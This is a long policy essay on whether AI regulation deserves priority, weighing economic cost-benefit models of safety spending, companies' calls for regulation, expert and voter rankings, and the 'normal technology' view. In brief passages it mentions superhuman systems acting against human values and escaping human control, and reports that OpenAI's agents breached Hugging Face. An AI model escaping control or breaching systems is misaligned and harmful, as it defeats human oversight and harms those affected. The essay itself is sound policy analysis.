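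Other parts of Amodei's plan count against the charge. Companies that want to capture regulation usually ask for one lenient national law that overrides stricter state laws and shields them from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law "should not protect AI companies from liability". The waiting period would most burden companies that use their own best models to build better ones, and would barely affect a start-up that adapts someone else's model. The power to block training could stop Anthropic's main business.

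The support of Altman, Musk and Hassabis counts against the idea that the plan serves Anthropic alone, because their companies are behind Anthropic and have no reason to help it keep its lead. But all four companies would benefit from rules that kept newcomers out.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred to let lawsuits over harmful products discipline them. Leaders who believe what they say might still keep racing because they face a prisoner's dilemma, as the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests. Suppose two companies value the outcomes like this: 4 for racing while the other slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 for slowing down alone. Whatever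 its rival does, each company gains a point by racing. Both therefore race and get 2, though a law that slowed them both down would give each of them 3. A company in this position can sincerely ask for a law while continuing to race. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would do the same, so asking for a law is weak evidence of sincerity.

How much an appeal from company leaders should change a reader's mind depends on their motive. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is dangerous enough to need such laws. If the leaders would ask for them 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, their appeal should raise the reader's estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If they would ask 90% of the time in either case because they would profit from the laws, the estimate should stay at 20%, since their appeal is then not evidence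 for or against the danger.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what people believe than appeals are. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the quality of its alignment work. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research at the company continued. For the same reason, the commercial cost is probably also smaller than that of losing six weeks of progress. The company gave up far less than it would under the law it proposes.

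Self-interest can also lead companies to ask for too little regulation. A company that expects to be regulated has a reason to propose rules it can accept, and Lifland's criticisms are what one would expect if Anthropic had done so. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. One can hold that view without judging whether Amodei is sincere. The case for regulation also has supporters with much less to gain from it, including Bengio and many of the academics who told AI Impacts in 2023 that society should prioritize AI safety research more.

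## How much spending the risk would justify

Governments regularly decide how much to spend on preventing deaths that may never happen, for example when they set standards for cars or air pollution. Some economists have applied the method used for these decisions to AI. They convert the probability of a catastrophe into a sum of money, which a government can compare with the cost of safety measures.

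### The price of a 1% risk

American agencies value a life saved at about $10 million. They work this out mainly from how much more employers have to pay people to do slightly riskier jobs. If 10,000 people would each give up $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

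Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States, which is about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per head, which Jones rounds down to 5%.

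This is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If spending can remove only half the risk, the benefit is $50,000 a person, or about 3% of GDP a year for twenty years. If it can remove a tenth, the benefit is 0.6% of GDP a year over the same period.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by cutting back on ordinary economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might make sense. But 1.3 million Americans died of Covid despite the 4% loss, and Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount. The comparison mainly shows that a rich country will accept a large economic loss when people are already dying. It is weaker evidence of what voters would accept to prevent a danger that many of them doubt.

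### What the money buys

The simple sum leaves out how well safety spending works. Jones therefore built a model in which people face a single danger of extinction ten years from now, and can reduce it by spending money in the meantime. In simpler symbols than the original, the remaining risk is

*r* × [(1 − *f*) + *f* × (1 − *e*)^*X*]

Here *r* is the risk if nobody spends anything, *f* is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and *X* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate is *e*. The main case uses 1% for *r* and 50% for both *f* and *e*. Spending a whole year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and a second year's GDP lowers it only to 0.625%. Each extra dollar buys less safety, and giving it up hurts people more because they have less left to live on. Spending should rise until the last dollar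 buys a dollar's worth of safety.

The draft of March 2025 gives these answers:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
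| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and 65% of the simulations justified at least 1%, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. A third of the original simulations justified no spending, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. The main case would also justify no spending if the risk were 0.1%, or if spending were only a fifth as effective.

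These percentages are too high because the model mixes units of time. In the main case, people pay 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 each, to cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That reduction is worth only $33,000 each at $10 million a life. The model counts income in ten-year periods but values a life at about 180 times *one year's* consumption without converting between the two, which makes safety appear ten times as valuable as it should. Jones repeated the results in slides that August.

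The model multiplies the risk by the value of life, so the correction is to match each answer for a danger ten years away to a risk ten times as large. A 10% risk would then justify spending 15.8% of GDP a year, a 5% risk would justify 8.3%, and a 1% risk would justify nothing. With the main case's other values, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Most of the simulations with risks of up to 2% would justify no spending.

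The corrected model is therefore most sensitive in the range where expert estimates differ. AI researchers' median answers were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, while the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38%. Most of these estimates also cover the whole century or longer, whereas in the model the danger arrives within a decade or two. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 may put the chance in the next ten years well below 2.4%.

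Large budgets could still be worthwhile at a 1% risk if spending reduces the risk by more than the main case assumes. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. With the main case's values, it would lower the risk by only 0.033 points. Jones had no data to estimate how much spending reduces the risk and tried a wide range of values instead.

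### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume that spending reduces risk much more effectively. They estimate that a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

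Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, and get $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes the test even though this figure excludes foreign lives and the smaller disasters the package would prevent. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

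The $400 billion is about 1.3% of one year's GDP. In the main case of the other model, spending that much would lower each person's risk by about 0.0045 points. Shulman and Thornley expect roughly twelve times that reduction for the same money. This difference matters more than any disagreement about the value of a life.

The package includes up to $10 billion over the decade for research on AI safety and governance, a very small share of the total. By the same arithmetic, that sum is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Even someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% could agree, because that risk, spread evenly to 2100, is about 0.05% a decade, and the research would need to remove only about 3% of it. A budget of a billion dollars a year is therefore easy to justify on almost any estimate, but justifying one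 of hundreds of billions requires either a risk of several percent in the near future or very effective spending.

### What safety work achieves and what it gets

Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, because no AI catastrophe on this scale has happened. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours. They find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, and their best guess is five in a thousand. The MIT panel's estimates of how much policy could reduce the risks were also judgements, and they left out what the measures would cost.

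Newer models have the same gap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies how an AI company should divide its computing power between safety research, building more capable AI and serving customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. But these results depend on the values Gan chose for how well safety research works.

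Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that avoiding existential risk from AI is worth at least 10% of consumption every year, even using risk estimates as low as Yann LeCun's. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But they calculate what people should pay for complete safety. Like the $100,000, this is an upper limit on what safety is worth, and a government can't use it to determine whether spending another billion dollars would do any good.

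Actual spending is small but growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the main charitable funders, whose grants total about $540 million in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some grants appear twice. The 2026 total would be nearly twice the billion dollars a year in the American package, although the package was meant to be government money and some of these grants go to other countries. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, they put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year.

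The bulletin leaves out spending by governments and AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of the computing power the company devoted to AI research and development in one week of July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company saying that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, so the 6% figure probably understates the effort. Even if companies and governments together spent ten times as much as donors, the total would be about $20 billion, or 0.06% of American GDP.

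Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The slides from August 2025 suggest that $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP, would be easy to justify. Ten years of that would cost about $3,000 a person and break even if it lowered the risk of death by 0.03 percentage points. Safety researchers probably couldn't make good use of 50 times their present funding within a few years, but the money need not all go to research. A country could also "spend" 1% of GDP on safety by developing AI more slowly and giving up that much output, as Americans gave up 4% of GDP during Covid.

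### How much risk faster growth would be worth

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone as soon as people start to use it. The highest risk worth taking depends mainly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Economists use a number called γ to measure how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. With today's consumption set to 1, wellbeing when γ is 2 equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. Wellbeing is therefore 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. So immediate infinite wealth would be worth at most a one-in-seven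 risk of extinction. The limit in the full model is half that, because people would get part of the gain from ordinary growth anyway.

| Highest extinction risk worth taking | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

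If γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1. The right value may also differ from person to person. People with low incomes gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to take the gamble than rich people do.

The last row is much higher because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer has good reason to accept some risk from an AI that could cure it. If AI would halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, each year of delay adds 0.5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying. Slowing AI by a year is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed would have to lower it by about a tenth of a point.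 The halved death rate is a guess, and a very optimistic one for the first few years.

### Whether extinction is like other deaths

The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about tiny risks, and it may not hold for large ones. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would not accept $10 million for certain death, and almost nobody could pay $10 million to avoid it. Even for a 1% risk, the implied price is $100,000, more than most people earn in a year. Scaling the figure in proportion to the risk therefore overstates what people could pay to remove a large risk. The spending model partly allows for this, because giving up consumption hurts more the less people have left.

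The method could also understate the loss. Jones points out that it treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people consider extinction worse. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The share rose to 50% when the question prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they imagined a future much better than the present.

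Counting future generations in full can justify almost any sacrifice. If trillions of people might live after us, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction has enormous expected value. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government that followed this reasoning would have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny gains in safety, and that voters would vote it out.

Giving the future more weight also makes the acceptable risk depend heavily on whether AI lengthens lives. When γ is 2 and AI offers infinite wealth, Jones finds that the extra weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

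Shulman and Thornley think governments can avoid this problem by counting only the benefits that ordinary cost-benefit analysis includes. They expect this to reduce existential risk nearly as much as counting every benefit would, because the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and, once those are in place, the rest add little. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance of an engineered outbreak and a 10% chance that such an outbreak would destroy civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a monitoring system had already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation, the same laboratories would reduce the total by only 0.25 points. For measures that help only distant generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, governments could spend what citizens are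 willing to give. If each American gave $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

This reply works well for a government deciding whether to fund a safety programme. It works less well for deciding whether to build a technology that might end humanity, because much of the disagreement there is about how much to value everyone who might live later.

### Other dangers that pass the same test

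These calculations apply to other risks as well as AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in measures that Shulman and Thornley name, nearly $300 billion is for preventing pandemics, and up to $10 billion each is for reducing the risks from nuclear war and AI. Pandemic measures cost more because they include vaccines, protective equipment and a national system for detecting new pathogens in wastewater.

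The evidence for pandemic spending is also firmer. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Unlike the case for AI spending, this case doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

All three programmes can pass a cost-benefit test, since each only has to be worth more than it costs. Ranking them would require knowing how much an additional dollar spent on each would improve safety.

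## The argument from scale, timing and neglect, and AI's rank among other issues

Many advocates of AI policy argue that AI will affect nearly everything governments do, that rules are easiest to make before the technology becomes entrenched, and that too few people are working on them. These advocates don't rely on spending estimates like Jones's.

### How much AI could affect

AI's consequences could "dwarf other global concerns", Dafoe wrote in his 2018 research agenda. He expected AI to change work, health, inequality, the power of states over their citizens and the security of nuclear weapons. He described four routes to catastrophe:

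- Rulers could use lie detection, surveillance and autonomous weapons to make dictatorship very hard to overthrow.
- AI could make it tempting to strike first, or speed up a crisis beyond human control, and so lead to nuclear war.
- Superhuman systems could act against human values.
- Competition could force countries and companies to give up what they value, bit by bit, to keep up with rivals.

Only the third route requires AI to escape human control, so people who think AI will remain a tool can still accept most of this argument. Dafoe also defines transformative AI more broadly than Karnofsky, including AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power even if the change is smaller than that of the Industrial Revolution. This makes the premise easier to accept but supports a weaker conclusion, because a pandemic or a major war could also cause changes of that size.

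In a 2020 essay, Dafoe compared AI to the combustion engine, which made suburbs, strategic bombers and climate change possible. Nobody intended most of these effects, and no single person could have prevented them. He expects AI to have similarly wide effects, which would tie policy areas together. For example, the rivalry between great powers and the way governments apply competition law to AI companies already affect each other.

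### One policy area or part of many

One objection to treating AI policy as a single area is that governments could handle AI as they handle the combustion engine. They have no single policy on the engine and deal with its effects through transport, environmental and defence policy. Under this approach, health regulators would judge medical AI and defence ministries would judge autonomous weapons.

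Breadth also makes it easy to count the same stakes twice. Suppose ten policy areas each have 100 points at stake, and AI accounts for 30 points in each. AI policy then seems to have 300 points at stake, three times as much as any other area, but all of those points also belong to other areas. The same method could put education or tax policy first. A fairer count would include only what existing ministries can't handle with their usual powers. If they can handle 25 of every 30 points, AI policy is left with 50, half as much as an ordinary area.

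The rest is mostly policy on general-purpose models themselves. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire warns that the same models can find weaknesses in secure software and guide an untrained person through engineering a dangerous virus. A health or bank regulator is not well placed to test for both dangers, but one set of tests before release could reduce both.

McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants a much broader programme that includes safety tests, limits on government surveillance, income support for displaced workers, taxes that share the gains, and controls that keep American chips and models from China. Much of this is labour, tax and trade policy. McGuire argues that the parts depend on each other, since a larger lead over China would give the United States more room to regulate at home. That is a good reason for ministries to coordinate,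 but they could do so without treating everything that involves AI as one policy area.

The case for treating AI as a separate policy area also depends on which kind of AI people have in mind. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, the policy analyst Dean Ball distinguishes "really good LLMs" (large language models) from future systems that might force society to rethink almost every institution. He guesses that such systems will first appear between 2029 and 2035. Existing agencies could probably handle most uses of good language models, but agencies working separately could hardly handle a technology that changed almost every institution at once. The case for a separate area therefore depends partly on the same forecasts that divide AI researchers and economists.

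### Acting early and knowing enough

Dafoe wanted countries to agree on principles for AI while the stakes are still fairly low. This could work partly because nobody yet knows who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build advanced AI. The winner would get 8 and the loser nothing, while a deal to share the benefits would give each country 5. If both have an even chance of winning, racing is worth 4 to each on average, so both prefer the deal. Once one of them is sure to win, it prefers to race.

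The drawback of regulating early is that rule-makers know less about what they are regulating. This is often called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. While a technology is easy to change, people can't foresee its effects, and by the time they can see them, it is hard to change. Amodei says that AI developers who wanted to act responsibly faced a version of this dilemma. They expected AI to reshape all of policy within a few years, but people who judged it by what it could do at the time saw something more like a new consumer app.

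Nobody knows how much time there is. Dafoe, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, describes "an unknown, but plausibly impending, deadline". Even the people building a technology can badly misjudge when it will arrive. Dafoe's agenda gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later.

More evidence doesn't guarantee good rules. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* gives the example of the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, when the crisis was already obvious. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, but the threat was changing, and illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths, which continued through 2022.

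Whether to act early depends largely on whether a government can correct its mistakes. Suppose a danger will eventually cause a loss of 100 unless the right rule is in place, and any rule costs 10. A rule made now has a 40% chance of being right, and one made next year has an 80% chance. Let *p* be the chance that the danger arrives before next year. The expected benefits are:

| Choice | Expected benefit | Better than waiting if |
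| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait a year, then make a rule | 70 × (1 − *p*) | |
| Make a permanent rule now | 30 | *p* is above 57% |
| Make a rule now and pay 10 to revise it next year | 60 − 30*p* | *p* is above 25% |

A government that can revise its rule therefore has good reason to act on a much smaller chance of early danger. It can also prepare without making any rule. Dafoe thinks a detailed plan for the international control of AI, written many years in advance, is "almost guaranteed to fail", but that planning develops knowledge and trusted experts who can help when the time comes. In 1913, H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others foresee the need for global control. When governments tried to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on details nobody could have planned for, such as Soviet-American misunderstandings and the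 personalities of a few officials. The attempt failed, so foreseeing a problem may not be enough to solve it.

Other advocates favour preparation. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, that governments should employ experts who understand AI and can deal with crises. He was less sure that governments should rush to lead AI development, because this could make an arms race worse. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should keep their options open because AI could bring a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution within years or decades. McGuire warns that if politicians put off serious rules, they may write them hastily in a crisis and hurt American companies without protecting the public. But strong early rules could do damage too, especially if AI turns out to resemble earlier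 technologies, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues.

### Which choices are hard to reverse

In December 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI, Brundage wrote in *Time's Up for AI Policy* that decisions "made in the next few months" would shape how governments deal with AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work. He listed the first acts of the new Trump administration among the most important.

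At least one of those early choices lasted less than a year. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary said that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the same body early access to their models for review, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. This reversal counts against Brundage's claim, although the delay may still have deprived governments of time they needed.

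80,000 Hours warns that reversing a harmful government policy is much harder than correcting a mistaken think-tank report or changing a company's practice. Laws are harder to change than an administration's policy, since Congress can take years to pass a law and just as long to repeal it.

Some of the choices that are hardest to undo aren't government policies. A company that lets people download a powerful model can't recall the copies. If two armed forces have built their defences around AI, neither can safely give it up alone. A dictatorship that uses AI to prevent any opposition might last indefinitely. The timing argument is strongest where governments can prevent irreversible events with rules that can be changed later. It gives much less support to rushing through a detailed permanent law.

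### Whether AI policy is still neglected

Brundage told Wiblin he had moved from energy policy to AI policy partly because AI policy was more neglected. Very few people worked on it at the time. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe says his centre at Oxford, one of the main groups in the field, had almost a dozen people.

The AI safety field has grown quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* estimates that about 300 people worked on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. A 2025 count found 1,100, but included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and the charity now puts the total at a few thousand. By comparison, it notes, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental group, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. This gives a sense of how small the field is, but not of how many people AI safety needs, because conservation and AI safety involve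 very different work.

Neglect matters because the first people in a field can usually take on the most useful work. A common way to estimate the value of one more worker is to multiply three things:

value of solving the problem × share of it solved by 1% more workers × percentage increase that one worker represents

One person adds 0.33% to a field of 300 but only 0.033% to a field of 3,000. If the other two terms haven't changed, the value of an extra worker has fallen by 90% since 2022. But those terms may well have changed. AI's rapid progress is a reason to think more is at stake, and governments that now take the subject seriously are more likely to use good research.

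An argument that relies only on scale, timing and neglect leaves out how much progress extra work would bring. 80,000 Hours replies that the stakes justify much more work even if success is unlikely. This reply is reasonable for a few thousand researchers, who cost little compared with the possible loss. It is less convincing for expensive policies, which need better evidence that they would work.

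Political attention has grown even faster than the workforce. McGuire reports that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025. In 2026 the heads of the leading companies called for regulation, and data centres became an issue in the American midterm elections. AI is no longer a neglected political subject, but much of the attention is on economic growth. A member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force writes in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of the task force's thirty members focused on safety.

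Particular problems can also stay neglected after a subject becomes popular. In a post after leaving OpenAI, Brundage listed several that needed more people working on them. One was building the equivalent of traffic lights for AI agents, including ways to prove online that someone is human without revealing who they are. Another was deciding who is legally liable when AI causes a serious accident. Liability briefly drew attention when California lawmakers debated a safety bill, but that attention faded before anyone settled the question. Brundage thought the greatest obstacle might be that few people really felt how urgent the situation was. After the events of 2026, this is probably less true of company leaders, but the United States still has no law of the kind they have asked for.

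### How experts rank AI

Experts on other subjects can help place AI among the world's problems, which a survey of AI researchers can't do. For World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), over 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations rated the likely severity of 33 global risks. Their rankings included:

| Risk | Over two years | Over ten years |
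| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | Outside the top ten |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather | 4 | 1 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

Geoeconomic confrontation means countries using tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against each other. AI rises from near the bottom to fifth between the two lists, and no other risk rises further.

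Respondents also chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation came first with 18%, and AI came eighth with 4%, or about 50 people. AI ranked thirtieth for severity over two years. The difference most likely arises because the severity ranking reflects everyone's ratings, so a small group that was very worried about AI could push it up the one-year list without affecting the two-year list much.

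Both lists probably understate concern about AI, because they divide it among several categories. The World Economic Forum discusses fake videos made with AI under misinformation, and sanctions on AI and chips under geoeconomic confrontation. Those categories also cover old-fashioned propaganda and tariffs, which have little to do with AI, so their ranks can't be combined into one for AI as a whole. The answers are also out of date, since respondents gave them in August and September 2025, before AI solved famous mathematical problems and OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

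The ten-year list puts AI among the five most severe of 33 risks, which is the best expert support for the priority claim from outside the field. But respondents rated how severe each risk was likely to be, not how much policy could reduce it. They also were not experts on all 33 risks, and many may have rated AI highly based more on what they had read than on their own knowledge.

### How voters rank AI

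Ordinary Americans rank AI far lower when they choose the problem themselves. Each month Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. AI has no category, and the closest one, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1%, up from less than half a percent in most months since March. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that people elsewhere mostly name the economy, citing a Gallup survey of 107 countries in 2025.

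Questions that mention AI get very different answers. In October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Only about half said the same about promoting innovation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

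The same person can easily agree that AI should stay under human control and still not name AI as the country's main problem, because naming it would mean putting it ahead of inflation and immigration. Surveys of AI researchers show the same gap between what people name unprompted and what they say when asked.

Worries that touch people's own lives are more likely to influence their votes. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jeffrey Jones, 2026), which reports another Gallup poll, found that seven in ten people opposed building an AI data centre near them, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed.

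McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He expects AI to be 250 times more capable by then, or about eight doublings, based on studies that found capabilities doubling about every four months. But such studies usually measure things like the length of tasks AI can complete, and a 250-fold increase in task length won't necessarily disrupt people's lives 250 times as much.

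The forecast would require a very large change in public opinion, but such changes happen. In July 2007, 16% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important. By February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% did. AI could also decide an election without rising in Gallup's table, because a voter who loses a job to AI might answer "unemployment". McGuire's forecast is plausible if AI causes large job losses or a major accident before the election. Otherwise, the cost of living and dissatisfaction with the government will probably still matter more to voters than AI.

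### Importance and prominence

An issue is important if a lot depends on how well governments handle it, and prominent if many people are thinking about it. Gallup's open question mainly measures prominence. In May 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) reported that health care costs and the federal deficit were among the problems Americans considered biggest. That month, only 2% of Gallup's respondents named health care, and 2% named the deficit. Less than half a percent named diseases, though another pandemic could kill millions.

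People can therefore use AI's low rank to support opposite conclusions. Advocates of AI policy can say that it is a sign of neglect, but they must first show that AI is important. Sceptics can say that people with many problems to compare have judged AI less serious than the rest, but they must first show that those people are good judges of AI's effects.

Advocates also can't treat a low rank as proof of neglect and a high rank as proof of importance, because then no result could count against their argument. Most of the problems that 1% of Americans name never become the main issue in an election, so the financial crisis, a danger that voters noticed too late, is not a typical case.

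On the World Economic Forum's lists, experts rank AI thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten, so they expect its worst effects to come later. If they are right, and major laws take several years to pass, governments that wait for AI to reach the top of the two-year list will start legislating too late.

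## The argument that AI policy needs no special priority

If AI changes society over decades rather than years, governments can respond to its effects as they appear, without an emergency effort. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still consider AI important. They call even electricity and the internet "normal", because people stayed in control of them and their effects spread gradually.

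### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. In diffusion, people and firms adopt the products and, more slowly, workplaces, habits and laws change to fit them. They argue that benefits and harms both come mainly from use, so faster invention brings the effects forward only a little. If, for example, a method takes two years to invent, five to turn into reliable products and twenty to spread, doubling the speed of invention shortens the total from 27 years to 26.

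The need for safety slows the later stages wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as which defendants will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old, partly because newer models are harder to check. A tool for predicting sepsis from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which nobody would know early enough for a warning to be useful. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because developers could gather experience on real roads only as fast as was safe.

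Organisations take time to adapt to new technology, even where safety is not a concern. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Much of the knowledge within firms is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, with more and more jobs consisting of telling it what to do and checking the results. This expectation depends on their belief that AI will rarely be much more capable than people assisted by AI. They predicted that there are few real-world mental tasks at which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. Mathematics now looks like one of those few tasks, although a proof is much easier to check than a business strategy or a court filing.

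### The policies they want

"Normal" doesn't mean unregulated. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to:

- fund research on how criminals and others actually use AI
- require companies to report accidents and to be open about high-stakes systems
- protect whistleblowers and outside researchers
- hire more technical experts
- strengthen social safety nets, and consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts

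They call the general approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They think most of these measures would help however AI develops.

They oppose using licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models to limit who can obtain powerful AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. They argue that enforcement would have to become ever harsher, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. Leaving powerful AI to a few companies would also create single points of failure. If thousands of applications depend on one model, a flaw in it affects all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

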